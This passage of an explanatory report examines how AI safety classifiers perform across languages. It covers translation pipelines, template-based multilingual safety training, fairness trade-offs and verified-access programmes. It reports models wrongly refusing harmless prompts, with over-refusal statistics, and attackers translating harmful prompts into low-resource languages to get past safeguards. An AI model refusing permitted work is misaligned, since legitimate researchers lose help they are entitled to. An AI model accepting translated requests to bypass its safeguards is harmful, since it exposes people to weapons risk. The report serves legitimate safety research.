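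*Translate, then Detect* measures how often toxic comments score higher than harmless ones, not false positives at a threshold. Translating all texts into English might make a single threshold more workable. But translated English can differ in style from ordinary English, so the scores of legitimate texts could still shift.

The comments in the study were not technical, and the effect of translation on scientific terms has not been measured. A good translator could reduce false positives by resolving ambiguous words, such as the Spanish "bomba" (pump or bomb), before the text reaches the classifier. A poor one might turn "preparar el blanco" (prepare the blank sample) into "prepare the target". Translation can also cause misses. If a translator leaves the German word "Gift" (poison) unchanged, an English classifier may interpret it as a present.

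A small change to a chemical name can make it refer to a different compound, so developers could copy SMILES strings, registry numbers and names already in English into the translation unchanged. They could also classify both the original and the translation, and flag a text only if both scores exceed the threshold. This would reduce false positives but increase misses.

*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of safety policies in African languages, set its cutoff for translation quality by having native speakers check 20 translations in each of four languages. They found that policies kept their meaning when the quality score was above 70%. *UbuntuGuard* applies that cutoff to the other languages but warns that it may not hold for all of them.

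A translator can also refuse to translate a request. If the system passes the refusal on, the classifier receives only an apology in English and will probably rate it harmless. If the system instead flags every refusal, the translator's mistaken refusals become false positives. Translation also works poorly with output classifiers that check an answer token by token, because they would have to wait for enough text to translate.

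### Retraining with templates

A classifier that can't separate hazardous from legitimate text in a language needs better training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) introduces a way to produce training data in many languages, but uses it to teach chatbots when to refuse and does not train a classifier.

The method starts with a harmful English prompt and replaces the words that make it harmful with labelled blanks. A language model then translates this template, which it is less likely to refuse because the harmful content is gone. The model fills the blanks in the new language with harmful terms, harmless terms or local references such as the name of an extremist group. Other models check the results. The training set covers 44 languages and the main test covers 60.

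During training, the model first learns from examples of refusals and helpful answers. It then compares pairs of answers, most of them its own, and learns to prefer the better one. For a harmless prompt, that is the helpful answer rather than the refusal.

The table shows results for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, before and after both stages. "Refused" is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused, and "answered" is the share of harmful prompts (translated for languages other than English) that it answered unsafely.

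| Language | Apertus refused | Apertus answered | Olmo refused | Olmo answered | Llama refused | Llama answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.8% → 6.2% | 5.5% → 0.9% | 10.3% → 10.1% | 1.3% → 0.3% | 6.4% → 5.8% | 9.9% → 0.2% |
| Spanish | 15.2% → 4.8% | 8.1% → 0.8% | 6.5% → 12.3% | 11.9% → 1.6% | 7.8% → 5.0% | 12.9% → 1.0% |
| Hindi | 17.1% → 9.1% | 6.6% → 1.3% | 2.6% → 12.2% | 25.0% → 8.2% | 1.7% → 5.8% | 20.7% → 1.8% |
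| Thai | 11.7% → 7.3% | 10.5% → 1.1% | 1.7% → 26.2% | 35.9% → 3.0% | 1.0% → 6.3% | 20.2% → 1.6% |
| Korean | 5.4% → 10.3% | 16.6% → 1.1% | 1.1% → 36.2% | 38.6% → 2.8% | 1.0% → 5.9% | 30.7% → 2.1% |
| Swahili | 7.1% → 10.5% | 13.9% → 1.4% | 0.3% → 45.1% | 20.3% → 1.0% | 5.8% → 5.6% | 16.8% → 2.6% |
| Amharic | 0.0% → 4.3% | 31.8% → 1.3% | 0.6% → 0.0% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 0.0% → 4.5% | 15.3% → 3.6% |

Training made the models much less likely to answer harmful prompts in every language, except for Olmo in Amharic. Averaged over the languages other than English, the refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 10.3% to 6.3% for Apertus, but rose from 4.5% to 5.3% for Llama and from 2.7% to 19.8% for Olmo. Olmo's English rate barely changed, so training left it with a large gap between English and the other languages.

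The Amharic results for Llama show why both harmful and harmless prompts matter. Unsafe answers to harmful prompts with local references fell from 25.0% to 0.0%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 4.5%. That increase could be a single refusal among 22 prompts, and Neuwinger and colleagues mark some of these results as based on fewer than 30 responses per language.

Some of these refusals may also be reasonable. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because the prompt still seemed harmful with harmless terms in the blanks.

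Neuwinger and colleagues report that the protection against harmful prompts carries over to 16 languages absent from training. In those languages, however, Llama's average refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from about 4% to 7%, while the rate stayed close to 5% in the languages used in training.

#### Would this work for classifiers?

The translation method should also work for classifiers, because they need harmful and harmless examples in each language, as chatbots do. Templates would reduce the number of examples lost when translators refuse. The training made the chatbots worse at mathematics, but that would matter little for a separate classifier.

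Llama refused 14.1% of harmless prompts in other languages after the first training stage and 5.3% after the second. Developers could adapt the second stage to a classifier by collecting its false positives in each language and retraining it on them.

Including ordinary text in the training data also matters. In an English test of harmless cybersecurity prompts, a version of Apertus trained only on the safety data refused 38.7% of the prompts after the first stage, while one also trained on general instructions refused 4.6%.

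The templates keep the question and replace the dangerous term, so a classifier could learn to flag the term wherever it appears. This is a problem for scientific text, where a toxicologist's legitimate question contains the same term as a hazardous one but asks something different. HaloGuard's paired prompts change the purpose instead, which is closer to what is needed, but its results in Hindi and Thai suggest that matched examples in every language may not be enough.

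## What wrongful blocks cost experts who do not work in English

A developer who adjusts a classifier for Korean has to decide which measures of accuracy should be the same as in English. Equal false-positive rates give an honest chemist the same risk of a wrongful flag in either language. Equal miss rates give an attacker the same chance of getting through. Equal precision means that a reviewer who opens a flagged exchange is equally likely to find a real hazard. Each could reasonably be called fair, but a classifier usually can't achieve all three.

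### Why the fairness criteria conflict

A classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends partly on how common hazardous requests are. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of legitimate requests and detects 95% of hazardous ones in both English and Korean. If 1% of English requests are hazardous, 100,000 requests produce 950 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, a precision of 49%. If only 0.1% of Korean requests are hazardous, 100,000 requests produce 95 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, a precision of 9%.

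Where h is the share of requests that are hazardous, the error rates and precision are tied together:

false-positive rate = h ÷ (1 − h) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation for scores that American courts use to predict reoffending, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If h differs between two groups and precision is the same, the false-positive rates or the miss rates must differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If scores are calibrated within each group, the average score for legitimate members and the average score for hazardous members can't both be the same across the two groups, unless h is the same in both or the scores predict perfectly.

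The table applies this to the Korean example, assuming the same bell curves as in the earlier threshold example and no difference between the languages.

| Language and rule | Legitimate texts flagged | Hazardous texts missed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 1% hazardous | 1.0% | 5% | 49% |
| Korean, 0.1% hazardous, same error rates as English | 1.0% | 5% | 9% |
| Korean, calibrated scores and one shared threshold | 0.18% | 14% | 32% |
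| Korean, same precision as English | 0.08% | 20% | 49% |

Equal precision in both languages would spare honest Korean users most of their false positives, but an attacker would be four times as likely to succeed in Korean as in English, and so would have good reason to switch languages.

The false-positive rate matters most to a scientist because it measures the risk to their own work. Precision becomes important when the developer does more than block a request. If a company suspended accounts after a single flag, about ten of every eleven suspensions would be mistakes at 9% precision.

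Anthropic's published block rates cover all languages together, so they can't be used to work out h for any one language. h need not be lower outside English. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, cite tests in which translating harmful prompts raised attackers' success against GPT-4 from under 1% in English to over 50% in Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Anyone with a translation program can try this, so a few outsiders could make up a large share of the requests in a language with little traffic. A calibrated classifier would then score every Zulu text higher. In the model above, if 10% of Zulu requests were hazardous, other people's attacks would raise the false-positive rate for honest Zulu speakers from 1% to about 4%.

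A classifier that separates hazardous from legitimate text less well in some languages, as HaloGuard does in Hindi and Thai, cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same miss rate in every language.

### What is known about working scientists

There is far less evidence about scientists and clinicians than about test prompts. None of the studies that measured refusals or language gaps observed experts working in languages other than English or examined what a block had delayed. Complaints after the launch of Claude Fable 5 show that wrongful blocks frustrated its users, but they can't be used to calculate a rate for each language, and they leave out people who gave up without complaining.

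Scientists take longer to read or write in a second language whether or not a classifier is involved, so studies of that extra time don't measure the harm from wrongful blocks.

If errors are independent and the false-positive rate is 1% per request, 18% of 20-request sessions would include at least one wrongful flag. At 5%, 64% would. For a researcher who runs one such session a day, a language gap of four percentage points per request could therefore mean interruptions on most working days instead of fewer than one in five. In practice errors cluster by subject, so some researchers would rarely be blocked, while others would be blocked every time they returned to the same project.

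The damage also depends on what replaces the blocked answer. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model available only to vetted users, allows a rough comparison. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point loss is small, but an average over a whole benchmark can hide a large loss in one field.

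On a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the less capable Opus 5.5, with its safeguards removed, scored 82.6%. A protein designer who falls back to Opus might therefore get an answer nearly as good. But ordinary users get Opus with its safeguards on, so its filters could block the request too. The scores don't measure how much time a laboratory loses to such blocks, or whether it loses more when working in a language other than English.

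Lucas and colleagues argue that false refusals push people to switch languages or move to less regulated services. If a Korean chemist rewrites a blocked question in English and gets an answer, the developer records one flagged Korean request and one successful English request. The chemist has to do the extra work, and later Korean traffic may contain fewer of the difficult questions the developer needs to fix the classifier. A developer could check its logs for this by counting how often people repeat a flagged request in English within a few minutes.

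### The developers' argument

Anthropic defends its strict biology safeguards by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, whereas a wrongful block is a frustration. It also argues that good and bad uses are hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A capable attacker can present a weapons project as similar research. In its 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, the US intelligence community judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

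*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, supports the premise that the models are becoming more useful for such work. It reports that successive models have improved on tasks ranging from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for lab machinery. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors because their safeguards refuse questions, but scores still generally rise even when refusals count against them.

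The argument can be put as a condition. Blocking is worthwhile if

average harm prevented by a correct block ÷ cost of a wrongful block > wrong flags ÷ correct flags

In the English example, there is about one wrong flag for each correct one, so for blocking to be worthwhile, a correct block has to prevent only slightly more harm than a wrongful one causes. In the Korean example, it has to prevent more than ten times as much. Preventing a pandemic would justify even thousands of wrongful blocks. But most correct flags presumably don't prevent an attack, because the person may be curious, lack the materials, or find the answer elsewhere. The threat assessment and the capability tests make it credible that a few blocks could prevent enormous harm, but they don't estimate how many do.

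This is a good reason to make classifiers strict, but it does little to justify more false positives in some languages than in others. If a classifier flags more harmless Thai text because it processes Thai poorly, the additional flags add no protection.

The argument does cover one kind of gap. A developer may deliberately lower the blocking threshold in Thai to stop attackers from exploiting a weak classifier, and honest Thai speakers then face more wrongful blocks until the developer builds a better one. Building one takes people with a rare combination of skills. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that most specialists in attacking models lack expertise in biological risk, while most biologists have no experience of attacking models, so the company pairs them. Testing a Thai biology classifier also requires fluent Thai. The shortage of such people helps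 explain why the gap might last, but Thai scientists would still bear the wrongful blocks.

### The critics' argument

Lucas and colleagues argue that safety systems built around English let through more harmful content and refuse more legitimate requests in languages with little digital text. They call this a "dual curse" on speakers of those languages. Their position paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, draws on a review of 207 studies, 189 of which dealt only or mainly with English.

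Lucas and colleagues have much better evidence for the first half of the claim. Their main figures come from a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, in which GPT-4 produced harmful content 1% of the time in English and about 35% of the time in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. They acknowledge that these results need replication in more languages. The paper's opening attributes the same failures to GPT-5 but cites only the 2024 study, which predates GPT-5.

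The paper's main figure on wrongful refusals is a drop of about 20 percentage points in instruction-following between English and the low-resource languages, but a model can also fail to follow an instruction because it misunderstood. The paper also describes a Javanese-speaking student who is refused an answer about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia, while an English speaker gets an informative one. That would be a serious wrong, but because it concerns history, it is weak evidence that a biologist would be refused, particularly as the newer models in the HealMed test declined almost no medical questions in any language.

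The paper's own experiment is more relevant because it tested classifiers. Lucas and colleagues ran 20 guard models on harmful content in 50 English dialects. Average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects, with the worst result 27.2 points below standard American English. Showing the models eight worked examples cut the average gap to 1.8 points, but largely because accuracy in standard English fell to 67.7%. Training them on dialect data cut the gap to 0.2 points or less and brought accuracy to 97.4%, but the miss rate stayed 5.6 to 6.4 points higher for speakers of six dialects.

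So a guard can lose a great deal of accuracy without any change of language or script. But overall accuracy combines wrongful flags and misses, and the difference that remained after training was in misses. The experiment also partly conflicts with the paper's thesis that safety training added after a model's initial training can't repair the damage, because later training repaired most of it for classifiers. The paper cites the remaining misses as support for its thesis, which is fair for those six groups of speakers.

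The two sides disagree less about weapons than their wording suggests, because Lucas and colleagues accept universal limits on weapons instructions and want communities to define only the harms that vary by culture. They ask developers to publish the rates of successful attacks and false refusals for each of about 20 to 25 languages, using matched prompts and fluent human reviewers. They also want developers to publish the widest gap between English and any other language. This would require large samples, since chance alone can produce a wide gap.

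Deciding who defines a false refusal is a harder problem. The paper would let the affected community define the policy. A Kenyan virologist's blocked dual-use experiment might well count as a false refusal under that policy, but not under Anthropic's narrower definition.

### Verified access

Developers mainly help such researchers by checking who they are and then relaxing the safeguards for them. Anthropic does this through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with rules more permissive of biology. This addresses the main difficulty for a legitimate virologist, since the text of a request often can't show what the person intends.

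Anthropic invites life-science researchers to apply but describes the users of Mythos 5.2 as vetted organisations. Liu, who applied to the parallel cybersecurity programme, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the previous version was also open to vetted individuals. Whether individuals qualify matters to a clinician in a small practice. The Mythos 5.2 page lists no eligible countries, required documents or application languages for the life-science programme.

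Anthropic's general instructions for verifying identity give some idea of what an applicant might face. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID, which it accepts from most countries, and may require a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. These requirements seem manageable in most countries, but the life-science programme may use different ones.

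Nationality could be a bigger barrier than language. VOI's *Anthropic Launches AI For Science Program* reports that citizens of Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Syria, among others, could not apply to a separate Anthropic scheme that gives researchers free usage credits. If the verification programme had the same rule, it would exclude most scientists who write in Chinese, however accurate the classifier was on Chinese text. Governments can also restrict access. After US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations once the US government approved.

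Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes credits of up to $50,000 per project and a subscription plan for principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, who can add the members of their laboratories. This support makes access cheaper but does not relax the safeguards, so a Brazilian laboratory on the plan still faces the same biology classifier.

OpenAI's narrower scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was open as of July 2026 to select institutions that already had a service agreement with the company. Institutions request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the system still blocks anything associated with weapons. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction"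 for some legitimate researchers. It mentions no restriction by country or language, but a university without a contract has no account representative through whom to request an application.

Verification programmes can narrow or widen the gap in wrongful blocks between languages, depending on which experts they admit. In an invented example, a classifier wrongly flags 10% of dual-use research requests in English and 15% in Korean, and verification cuts those rates to 1% and 1.5%.

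| Researchers verified | Average rate in English | Average rate in Korean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 15.0% | 5.0 points |
| 40% of both groups | 6.4% | 9.6% | 3.2 points |
| 40% of English users, 10% of Korean users | 6.4% | 13.7% | 7.3 points |

If 40% of the English-language researchers are verified, the gap widens unless at least 27% of the Korean-language researchers are verified too. OpenAI's reliance on existing contracts makes unequal take-up likely, because it favours institutions in countries where the company already has large customers. Anthropic's programme may or may not lead to unequal take-up. Publishing the number of applications and approvals by country, along with each applicant's working language, would largely show whether take-up is unequal.

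Verification also changes the rules a classifier applies without making it more accurate in other languages. A more permissive classifier could still block a verified Korean virologist if it misclassifies Korean text. A Thai botanist whose leaf measurements trigger a biology classifier does no restricted work, so a verification programme for people who do would be a poor fit.
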